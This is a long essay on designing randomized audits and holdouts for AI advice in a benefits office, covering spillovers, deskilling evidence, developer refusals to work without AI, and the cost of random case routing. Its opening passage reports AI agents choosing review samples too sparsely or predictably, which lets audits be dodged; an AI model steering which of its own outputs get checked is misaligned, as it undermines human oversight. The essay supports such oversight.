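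An AI agent that manages an office's workflow shouldn't choose which of its own recommendations people check. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked 2026 models to pick about 1% of requests at random for human review. The models picked too few or picked predictably, but they closely followed a random draw when the researchers supplied one. A predictable choice can produce the right number of audits every month and still be useless, because anyone who works out the pattern can keep a claim from being audited. The paper's evidence supports generating the random numbers in trusted code and giving the AI a fresh one for each decision. The AI can then carry out the result.

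### Keeping the comparison clean

The AI has to advise on every claim before the draw, so that the draw can't influence its advice. The office should then save the advice where reviewers can't open it, along with the time it was produced, the version of the AI, its instructions and the documents it used. The office can't rely on regenerating hidden advice months later, because a newer version of the AI might give a different answer.

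Even the version number may not be enough to identify the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a RAND-led study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how language models affect human performance. One had noticed that what was supposedly the same model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. An update that affects both groups at once doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result then covers more than one version of the system. The benefits office could ask its supplier to keep each version fixed for a set period. It could also run the same 200 old claims through the AI every week and look for changes in the answers.

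Even a few exceptions can distort the measured effect of the advice. Suppose the office lets reviewers reveal the hidden advice when they are stuck, and they do so on the 50 hardest of the month's 500 hidden-advice claims. Without the advice, they would have agreed with the AI on 25 of those 50 and on 375 of the other 450, or 80% overall. But the office observes unaided decisions only on the 450, where agreement is 83%. Agreement is usually 97% when reviewers see the advice, so the advice now seems to raise agreement by 14 points instead of 17. The office has no unaided decisions on the claims where reviewers relied on the AI most, and no later calculation can show what those decisions would have been.

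Under HMRC's manual, staff must never reject a random case because of how it looks. But the benefits office will need a few exceptions, for example when a reviewer knows the claimant. A supervisor outside the reviewer's team should approve each exception and log it as they would a transfer between reviewers. Analysts should still count the claim in the group the draw assigned it to.

Reviewers may also get help that the log doesn't record. Some staff may refuse to work without AI, and others could paste a claim into a chatbot on their phones. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Suggested remedies included blocking websites, monitoring what the control group uses and offering an amnesty after the study to people who admit to breaking the rules. A permanent scheme has no end date, so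 the benefits office might run an anonymous survey every quarter instead of an amnesty.

### Analysis and publication

The office should decide how it will analyze the results before it sees them, as an invented example in UK government guidance shows. Two groups of officers, one with the AI and one without, each assess about 20,000 applications. The group with the AI rejects 10%, and the group without it rejects 5%. Rejected applicants in both groups appeal at the same rate and succeed at the same rate. The guidance concludes that the AI helped officers reject more ineligible applications without rejecting more legitimate ones.

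That conclusion doesn't follow. If 4% of rejected applicants in each group appeal successfully, there are 40 successful appeals among the 1,000 people rejected without the AI and 80 among the 2,000 rejected with it. The AI has doubled the number of legitimate applicants known to have been turned away, and some others probably never appealed. The guidance divided successful appeals by rejections, but answering its question required dividing by all applications. The benefits office should write down in advance what it will count and what it will divide by, and ask someone outside the project to check both.

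The office also needs to limit how many results it treats as signs of real change. If it tests ten measures every month at the usual 5% significance level, it will run 120 tests a year and get about six false alarms even if nothing changes. It would do better to choose two or three main measures and decide beforehand what would trigger action. For example, if unaided agreement with the AI rises by 5 points over a quarter, the office could hide the advice on 20% of claims for the next three months to find out more.

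Publishing on fixed dates makes it harder to hold back an unwelcome result. HMRC publishes an annual estimate of unpaid tax, most recently in *Measuring tax gaps 2026 edition* (2026), with an annex on its methods. A yearly report would also suit the benefits office, because a 5% sample gives imprecise results after only one month. The office could add a short quarterly update on how often reviewers agree with the AI.

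A published figure is still only as reliable as the records behind it. Curda found that one official calculated the Board of Veterans' Appeals' accuracy rates and that nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined. It also supplied two versions of its error records for fiscal year 2020, one with 208 errors and one with 199, and could not explain the difference. The benefits office could avoid these problems by archiving its raw data and having a second analyst recalculate every published figure from written instructions.

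### When reviewers recognize audited claims

Reviewers can see when the AI's advice is missing. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said this is why researchers often can't hide from people whether they are in the group with AI. People's expectations can then affect the result. A benefits reviewer who knows that the office is studying her unaided decisions might take unusual care over them. The advice would then seem less useful than it is, and reviewers would seem more capable without it than they usually are.

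A permanent scheme may reduce this problem, because reviewers soon get used to handling about one claim a day without advice. No study in this field seems to have tested that. The interviewees suggested hiding the group assignments from the people who assess the outcomes. The benefits office can easily do this, because the staff who later check whether a claimant was entitled don't need to know whether the first reviewer saw the advice.

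The audit holdout has a different problem, because a second reviewer who recognizes an audit knows that no money depends on the decision. The office can disguise audits by mixing them with the real claims whose advice is hidden. Each reviewer receives about 25 of those real claims a month. If each also receives about 25 holdout claims, in the same format and queue, a claim without advice is equally likely to be real or an audit, so the reviewer has reason to treat every one as real. The office should tell staff that some of their claims are audits, but not which ones.

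For the disguise to work, the file must look as it did before the first decision, without the first reviewer's conclusions or any later letters. The software must also stop the second decision from reaching the claimant. If a claim needs a telephone call, repeating the call will reveal the audit, so the office may have to let second reviewers use the notes from the first one.

SSA uses a simpler precaution when it refers cases to its Appeals Council. A case chosen by selective sampling may come with a statement of the suspected problem, but when staff refer a randomly sampled case without examining it first, they label it only as a random sample case. The label tells the Council how the case was chosen without suggesting what problem to look for.

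### Who should run it

Few people in the office's chain of command would be neutral about the audit results. A finding that human review adds nothing would threaten the review manager's budget, and perhaps the reviewers' jobs. It would also embarrass an agency that had assured the public that people make the decisions. A finding that the AI advice adds nothing would be just as unwelcome to whoever bought the system.

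To measure the quality of its decisions, the Board of Veterans' Appeals designed a program in which staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' drafts. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. Because the drafts were chosen at random, the study could measure the effect of review by comparing the reviewed cases with the rest. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back.

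Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the program's design probably caused this, because its accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. An agency that publishes the share of drafts without errors looks worse every time its checkers find an error. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, quotes the researchers as saying that the results give a "sobering picture" of agencies' ability to develop such programs internally. GAO later made four recommendations to the Board, which disagreed only with the one to study how consistent its judges' decisions are.

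A better arrangement would separate the people who run the scheme from the people it measures. HMRC goes some way toward this by having a central team of analysts select its random cases. At the benefits office, the review manager could supply the staff and software, while analysts who report to someone else control the code for the draw, the data and the publication date. Results for individual reviewers should not affect pay or discipline, partly because the results are so noisy and partly because reviewers who feared them would have a reason to get around the draw.

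Outside researchers would be more independent, but they depend on the agency for access. One practitioner in the RAND-led study said a contract can protect the right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues add that this may depend on each side's bargaining power. The same practitioner thought companies waste an opportunity when they introduce a product in phases without involving academics, because the delay already creates a comparison group at little extra cost.

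In January 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to collect and use data on the quality of their decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Agency Adjudication Offices* reports that the Conference also encouraged periodic evaluation and public communication. These aims are sensible, but an agency could meet them with a measure as lenient as the Board's.

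Whoever runs the scheme will need staff time that managers can't take back. At the benefits office, 500 second decisions a month would occupy one full-time reviewer, or 5% of the current staff. SSA spent at least $11.7 million on its quality reviews in fiscal year 2016. Its regional checks cost about $5.9 million for 12,561 cases, or roughly $470 each. SSA paused those checks twice in late 2016 because it needed the staff to finish pending decisions before new medical rules took effect. An office is most likely to suspend its audits in its busiest months, when reviewers also have the least time to question the AI.

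## How repeated use of AI changes the people being measured

Suppose the benefits office has hidden the AI's advice on 5% of claims for a year. A reviewer decides those claims alone, as everyone did before the office bought the AI, but by now she has seen advice on about 5,700 others. She may have stopped checking payslips line by line because the AI always caught the discrepancies, or she may have learned from it what to look for. Her unaided decisions therefore show how someone used to AI works when it is missing for one claim, not how she would be working today if the office had never bought it.

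Researchers call it a spillover when AI advice on one case affects how the same reviewer decides later cases. Comparing claims with and without advice still has a clear meaning when there are spillovers, but people can easily mistake the result for the total effect of introducing the AI.

### Four effects instead of one

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of advice into four effects. Y(past, now) is the average result, where "past" is 1 if reviewers always had advice on earlier cases and 0 if they never did, and "now" is 1 if they have advice on the present case and 0 if they don't.

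- The global effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). It compares always having advice with never having it.
- The immediate effect is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), or what happens when people see advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), which compares people who are used to advice with people who are seeing it for the first time.
- The skilling effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). It compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it, and a negative value is deskilling.

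The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because Y(0,1) cancels out. With invented figures for the benefits office after a year:

| Advice on earlier claims | Advice on this claim | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 94 |
| Never | Yes | 97 |
| Always | Yes | 95 |
| Always | No | 91 |

The immediate effect is +3 and the habituation effect is −2, so the global effect is +1. The skilling effect is −3.

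The office's own experiment compares the last two rows and finds that advice adds 4 correct decisions per 100. That figure correctly predicts the effect of hiding the advice on one more claim tomorrow, but it is four times what the office gained by adopting the AI. The experiment measures the global effect minus the skilling effect, or 1 − (−3), so the AI appears more valuable as people get worse at working alone. If reviewers who had never seen advice would have decided 96 of every 100 claims correctly, adopting the AI would have made the office's decisions worse, but the experiment would still show a gain of 4.

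Wang and Baiocchi point out that when the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs, the remedy depends on which one is negative. If advice does harm at first and helps later, people probably need time to learn how to use it, which they could do on practice cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, people may be relying on it too much or starting to ignore it. The two effects can't distinguish between these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. The override rate would also help, since it should fall if reviewers are relying too much on the advice and rise if they are ignoring it.

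At a Montreal hospital, the benefit of using AI may have faded within a single day. Doctors there used AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies. In their first three procedures of the day, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 49.9% of patients with the AI and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, the rates were 39.9% and 40.9%. The drop is consistent with doctors tiring of alerts, although patients scheduled late in the day may also differ from those scheduled early.

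### Why randomizing each claim does not solve the problem

Randomly hiding the advice on individual claims makes the claims with and without advice alike. But the same reviewers decide both groups, so even the decisions made without advice come from people exposed to it on other claims. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the usual estimate of the global effect must be wrong if results steadily improve or steadily worsen as people have advice more often.

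Changing the share of claims with advice doesn't fix this. Suppose that habituation and deskilling both grow in proportion to p, the share of claims on which a reviewer sees advice. The experiment's estimate is the immediate effect plus p times the habituation effect minus the deskilling effect. In the example that is 3 + p × (−2 + 3), or 3 + p. The office will estimate a gain of 3.5 points if it shows advice on half of claims, and 3.95 points if it shows advice on 95%. No share gives the true global effect of 1 point, because reviewers who rarely see advice don't form the habits that the office wants to study, and those who often see it bring their habits to the claims without advice too.

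Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three kinds of habit, assuming no skilling effect. In the first, people agree with the AI more as they use it more. The estimate's long-run error is then −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b, where p is the share of cases where people see advice, a is the AI's accuracy and b is how much constant exposure raises agreement. If people see advice on half of cases, the AI is right 90% of the time and constant exposure raises agreement by 20 percentage points, the experiment underestimates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points.

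The paper calls this habit automation bias, but in its model the habit improves decisions whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The reviewer in the model never knows anything the AI doesn't and follows good and bad advice equally often. A real reviewer who stopped catching the AI's mistakes would make worse decisions as she agreed with it more, so the error could go the other way.

Repeated use can cause alert fatigue, in which people follow the AI less after seeing it make mistakes. An experiment that hides half the advice also hides half the mistakes, so it overestimates how much the AI would help if people always saw its advice. People can also learn with practice when to trust the AI. Hiding half the advice gives them less practice, so the experiment underestimates the benefit.

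All three errors shrink as the share of cases with advice approaches 100%. At the benefits office, where 95% of cases have advice, the 8-point error in the first example would be 0.8 points. The main danger for a permanent scheme that hides advice in few cases is therefore the skilling effect, which these models leave out.

### How the share of cases with advice changes responses

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that how people respond to a piece of advice may depend on how often they receive advice. People like to use a consistent method. A judge who sees risk scores in only some cases may decide to ignore the scores so that she can treat every defendant the same way.

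Suppose that on 20 of every 100 claims, the AI would approve and a reviewer working alone would deny, and that they agree on the rest. When the reviewer sees advice on half of her claims, she follows it in 60% of the disagreements where it is shown. When she sees it on every claim, she follows it in 80%. If the office hides the advice on half of everyone's claims, it will find that advice raises approvals by 12 percentage points. If it gives half of the reviewers advice on every claim and the other half none, it will find an increase of 16 points. Both experiments show advice on the same number of claims, but only the second measures the effect of always having it.

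The error can also go the other way. If the AI flags possible fraud and a reviewer has time to investigate only a few claims a day, hiding half of the warnings will lead her to act on a larger share of those she sees. Randomizing by claim would then overestimate how often she would act on a warning if she saw all of them.

Raji and Liu simulated these responses with data from the Dane County trial, which hid the risk score in half of cases. In one simulation, judges ignored the score unless they saw it in more than 60% of their cases. Changing how the cases with a score were divided among the simulated judges changed the score's estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The trial's researchers had found no significant spillover, but Raji and Liu note that the researchers' test kept the share of cases with a score fixed, so it couldn't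 detect the effect of changing that share.

These simulations show how much an estimate could change if judges behaved this way, but not whether they do, which Raji and Liu leave to future work. The benefits office could find out by randomizing the share of claims on which reviewers see advice. For three months, five randomly chosen reviewers could see advice on half of their claims while the other 15 see it on 95%. If the five are less likely than the others to follow the advice when they see it, the share affects how much reviewers rely on advice. Until then, the office should be careful about starting with a large trial and later hiding advice on only 5% of claims, because the measured effect of advice might change at the switch even if the AI and the claims stay the same.

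### Staggering when advice starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing whether and when each reviewer gets AI advice. Some reviewers always get advice and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Medical researchers already use staggered starts in stepped wedge trials. Wang and Baiocchi add staggered removals and call the result a stepped double wedge.

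Suppose the trial has five periods. In the third, some people have had advice from the beginning, some have never had it, some have just received it and some have just lost it. Three effects are estimated by subtracting the results of people who have never had advice from those of another group. The global effect uses people who have always had it, the immediate effect uses people who have just received it, and the skilling effect uses people who have just lost it. Habituation is the difference between the results of people who have always had advice and those who have just received it. Each comparison is between people in the same period, so a change in the rules or in the mix of claims affects both groups.

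The design needs many reviewers. A trial with T periods has 2T different histories and needs at least one person for each, so five periods require at least ten people. With the benefits office's 20 reviewers, Wang and Baiocchi's formula assigns about three people to never have advice, two or three to always have it, about two to each starting date, and one or two to each stopping date. By the last period, only five or six people still count toward the global effect.

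Such small groups give very imprecise results. Suppose that reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the office estimates deskilling by comparing two people who have just lost the advice with three who never had it, the margin of error is about ±5.4 points, no matter how many claims they decide. That is larger than the 3 points of deskilling in the example. Combining several periods would help, but the same few people appear in most of them.

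If each period lasts a month, the immediate effect of advice will include some habituation, because a reviewer who has "just received" advice decides 500 claims with it before the month ends. Shorter periods would separate the two better but would require more groups.

Wang and Baiocchi's simulations show how large a trial has to be before the new design estimates the average global effect better than randomizing each case, counting both systematic error and noise. When constant exposure raised agreement with the AI by 10 points, the new design was better only with more than about 833 decision-makers. When it raised agreement by 20 points, about 175 were enough. With alert fatigue of the same strength, it took more than 5,800. A single office with 20 reviewers would therefore often get a more accurate estimate by randomizing each case, even though that method is biased, at least if there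 is no deskilling. But randomizing each case can't separate the four effects without strong assumptions about how habits form.

A large agency could run the staggered design across many offices. It might need to assign whole offices rather than individuals, because reviewers who sit together may copy one another's attitude to the AI. It would also have to keep the AI fixed. Wang and Baiocchi note that the assumption of a fixed AI fails when a language model adapts to its user, because both then change together.

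Few researchers have tried to measure how repeated use of AI changes people. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI search tool and a human check to find trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared decisions with and without advice from an algorithm. In all 274 trials they found, at least some people used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 trials (18.6%) looked at whether its effect changed with use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. The median number of decisions per person was 28, which a benefits reviewer would reach on her second day, before she had formed many habits.

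### Whether people get worse without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed the procedures in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

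In the later period, the detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%. A trial that began after the centers had introduced the AI would have compared this with the 22.4% rate without AI and shown a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' earlier rate. The pattern is the same as in the benefits office example, except that the global effect here is negative. Neither the 2.9-point gain nor the 3.1-point loss is statistically significant, so the Polish data don't establish that AI made detection worse overall.

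Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials of this kind of AI may have exaggerated its benefits because the doctors in their control groups had also become worse. That is possible if those doctors used AI with their other patients, but it wouldn't explain a benefit among doctors who had never used it.

The 6-point drop may have other causes. The centers began randomizing by date only after they introduced the AI, so the comparison with the earlier months isn't randomized. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to see other patients, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study didn't record how long they spent looking. Later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did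 not remove the drop. Much of it came from five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fall among the 14 male doctors was small enough to be chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of colonoscopies before the AI and 30.0% after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3% after they lost it, but some doctors with low rates performed few of the later procedures, and adjusting for differences between doctors leaves almost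 no gain over the first phase.

The Norwegian trial doesn't quite contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off after people stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to the benefits office, whose reviewers would see advice again on the next claim. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Among experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

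A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison with Poland because it installed AI in half of its examination rooms and kept examining patients without it in the others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years. As in Norway, the extra years of practice may have offset a loss. AI might even improve beginners' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six people.

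*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study was not randomized, and two later studies found no decline, so it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to benefits reviewers. Deskilling seems plausible enough for the office to measure, but the office shouldn't assume it has occurred. An audit holdout won't settle whether it has, because the second reviewer sees AI advice on most of her own claims.

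### When people refuse to work without AI

The unaided baseline can also become unreliable because people avoid working without AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem with software developers. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR started a second trial that August, but by the following February it considered the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

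The second trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for it. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of developers said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

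Randomization can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 80 is 20%. Even a fair random assignment of those 80 tasks would underestimate the average saving across all 100.

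In the trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true reduction is probably larger. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining or submitting tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, reweighted the results to allow for missing tasks and developers and got a reduction of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favored a large benefit, so this figure is closer to a test of how much selection could matter than a best guess.

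Benefits reviewers have less opportunity to do this because they don't choose their claims. They could still put off claims that come without advice or find reasons to hand them to someone else. The office should therefore compare waiting times for claims with and without advice.

A design that keeps some reviewers away from AI for months is more vulnerable because staff might resent it, change teams or take another job. Those who remained might be the ones who had the least use for AI. METR considered randomizing by developer and expected this to reduce the problem of missing tasks but worsen that of missing developers. The staggered design would face the same difficulty, and the longer people have relied on AI, the harder it will be to recruit anyone for the group without it.

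### Starting early, and whether the old baseline still matters

This is a good reason to start randomizing before everyone has the AI, because an office can't get back a full staff of unexposed reviewers once they have used it. An office with 20 reviewers could divide them at random into four groups of five and give the AI to one more group every three months. The last group would provide a baseline for nine months. People usually mind waiting for a new tool less than losing one they depend on, so if the office later withdrew the AI to measure deskilling, it could do so for a few people and a short time.

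An office that has already given everyone the AI has worse options. It could randomly assign new employees to work with or without advice for their first few months, but the results would apply only to beginners. It could also take a random sample of claims decided before it introduced the AI and have current reviewers decide them again without advice. That would show whether unaided decisions had changed, if the rules were the same and reviewers didn't recognize the claims as old.

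One objection is that people's performance without AI stops mattering once nobody works without it. Few people would judge an accountant by her long division without a calculator. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI reliably finds polyps, doctors may spend less effort searching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they find. On this view, losing some unaided skill is part of a sensible division of labor, and is unsafe only if an institution fails to keep the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it.

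METR has already moved to a baseline of people using an older AI model rather than no AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had AI and the same task, so nobody had a reason to hold work back. The pilot can measure how much more one model helps than the other, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

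The objection is right about many everyday decisions. If the benefits office is choosing between two versions of the AI, or between keeping its reviewers and letting the AI decide alone, it needs to know how its staff perform today, not how they would have performed without years of using AI. When the office plans for a system failure, how well staff now work without the AI also matters more than how well they used to.

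But the office needs the old baseline to learn whether it is becoming dependent on the AI. In the example, the AI adds 1 correct decision per 100 claims, or 100 a month, compared with never having had it. If the AI then fails for a month, the reviewers make 300 more mistakes than if they had never used it, which cancels three months of gains. A manager who knew only that advice adds 4 points would conclude that the reviewers had always needed the AI that much, when 3 of those points only replace skill they lost after the office introduced it.

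## What random routing costs in lost matching

A good manager assigns cases based on what she knows about her reviewers. At the benefits office, she may know that one reviewer used to keep the books for a small shop and can make sense of a self-employed claimant's accounts in ten minutes, that another is patient with angry callers, and that a third is falling behind because her father is ill. The software doesn't have this information. If the office assigns reviewers at random, the self-employed claimant will usually get someone who struggles to understand accounts.

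Matching loss is the harm done when cases no longer go to the reviewers best suited to them. Claimants bear most of it, through slower and worse decisions. If managers match cases well, random routing makes the office's decisions worse in order to measure their quality. A short trial limits this loss to a few months, but under permanent random routing it continues every month.

### Managers who know their staff

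A trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that managers do use such knowledge. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) followed 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases against companies in the second half of 2023. Managers chose the cases for 39 randomly selected analysts, and an algorithm chose them for the other 56. By the end of December, analysts had finished 44% of the cases managers assigned and 38% of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between sectors, analysts and cases, the researchers estimated that replacing managers with the algorithm cut timely completion by 5 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of about 40%.

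The alternative to the managers was an optimizing algorithm, not a lottery. It shuffled the cases at random within each economic sector and level of urgency, divided them evenly among the analysts and worked out which ones each analyst would have time for. It did this 100 times, and the agency kept the version that scheduled the most cases for completion by year-end. The algorithm ignored analysts' skill and experience, as a lottery would. But it also evened out workloads and put cases near their legal deadline first, so the 5 points don't isolate the effect of random routing.

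The details fit the efficiency objection well. When managers assigned cases, an experienced analyst's cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. When the algorithm assigned them, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The algorithm reduced timely completion by about 1 point for simple cases and nearly 10 points for complex ones.

The evidence is weak, though. The 5-point estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, and a test that reshuffled the analysts between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07. Without the adjustments for analysts and cases, the estimate is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable difference in fines or appeals. They also point out that the managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, so they may have matched more carefully than they normally do.

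Officials' knowledge can be valuable even when it isn't very good. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India that normally chose which factories to inspect. The trial randomly selected 481 of 960 plants in Gujarat for extra inspections, according to a summary of the same name by the research network J-PAL. The regulator had to spread the extra inspections at random among the 481. Inspections of these plants more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose.

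Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picked its targets. When it chose for itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might make ten visits a year to the ones it expected to be dirtiest. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants were polluting.

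This result is about how plants are chosen for inspection rather than which inspector visits them, so it applies more directly to audits than to routing. The benefits office decides every claim regardless of who reviews it, so random routing doesn't take attention away from the worst cases. The Indian trial is still a reason not to assume that informal judgment is worthless just because nobody can write it down.

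### What rotation showed in Michigan

The most detailed estimate of what matching could achieve comes from Michigan's child protection service, which assigns cases by rotation. When a report needs investigating, the local office gives it to the investigator at the top of a queue, who then moves to the back. The investigator recommends whether the child should stay at home or go into foster care. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) uses 322,758 of these investigations, which 908 investigators carried out between 2008 and 2016.

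An investigator can mistakenly place a child in foster care who would have been safe at home, or leave a child at home who is then maltreated. The researchers counted a new investigation within six months as maltreatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child in foster care, so the number of unnecessary placements is unknown. Researchers can still compare investigators because investigators receive cases by rotation.

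Let S be the share of children who would be maltreated if left at home. Because of rotation, S is the same on average for every investigator in an office. Investigator j places a share P_j of her children, and a share FN_j stay at home and are maltreated. She must therefore have placed S − FN_j of the children who were in danger, and the rest of her placements were unnecessary:

FP_j = P_j − (S − FN_j) = P_j + FN_j − S

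S is unknown, but it cancels when the researchers subtract one investigator's figure from another's. In the paper's example, one investigator places 2% of children and misses maltreatment in 9% of cases, while a colleague places 3% and misses 8%. Each investigator's two percentages add up to 11%, so they make unnecessary placements at the same rate, and the maltreatment the colleague prevents offsets her extra placements.

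Like the examiner designs described earlier, the method assumes exclusion, meaning that investigators affect later maltreatment only through the placement decision. Baron and colleagues cite earlier evidence that investigators' other actions, such as referring families to preventive services, make little difference.

They then simulated a better way to assign the cases. They called the quarter of cases with the highest predicted risk "high-risk" and found that some investigators were relatively better at these and others at the rest. The obvious reform is to send the high-risk cases to the investigators who handle them best, but this may cause those investigators to leave. In a survey, investigators were willing on average to take 3.6 low-risk cases to get rid of one high-risk case, and those with an above-median share of high-risk cases left at a 54% higher rate.

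The researchers' solution was to let investigators trade tasks. *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains this with an example in which each person starts with five hard tasks and five easy ones. Each person can trade easy tasks for hard ones, or the reverse, at personal rates that the agency sets to steer people toward what they do well. Anyone who dislikes the rates can keep the original ten tasks.

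In the main simulation, this reduced unnecessary placements by 1,017 (14%) and cases of missed maltreatment by 755 (1.5%). Total foster placements fell by 2.6%. Larger offices have more room for such trades, and unnecessary placements fell by 23% in the five largest counties. If the agency knew every investigator's preferences, the statewide reduction would be 39%.

The 14% reduction applies only to unnecessary placements, the rarer mistake. By the paper's estimates, investigators place children unnecessarily in about 2% of cases and miss maltreatment in about 16%. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, better matching reduces the total by only about 3%. Unnecessary placements may well deserve more weight, since taking a child from a safe home is a terrible thing to do. The 2% baseline is an extrapolation, so the 14% is less certain than the number of placements avoided.

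These figures compare rotation with an optimized assignment. An office that replaced its managers' choices with a lottery would lose that much only if the managers were already matching as well as the simulation does. And Baron and colleagues could estimate who was good at what only because rotation had given everyone similar cases.

Tax collection in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a similar example. In *Optimal Assignment of Bureaucrats*, Bergeron, Bessone and colleagues used the random assignment of tax collectors to work out which collectors should work together and which households they should visit. They estimated that the best assignment would raise 26% more revenue than the random one. Random assignment therefore gave up a lot of revenue, but without it the government would have found it much harder to identify the better assignment.

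### Drawing among qualified reviewers

An office can still match reviewers to claims if it draws at random only from the people qualified for each kind of claim, such as the four senior reviewers for complex ones. If any of the four could handle a claim equally well, choosing among them at random doesn't make the match worse.

Computer science conferences use a more refined version of this to assign papers to reviewers. Their software scores how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper, then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Some conferences now limit the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, mainly to make it harder for reviewers to conspire to review their friends' work. Their software finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total score within that limit, then uses them to draw the assignment at random.

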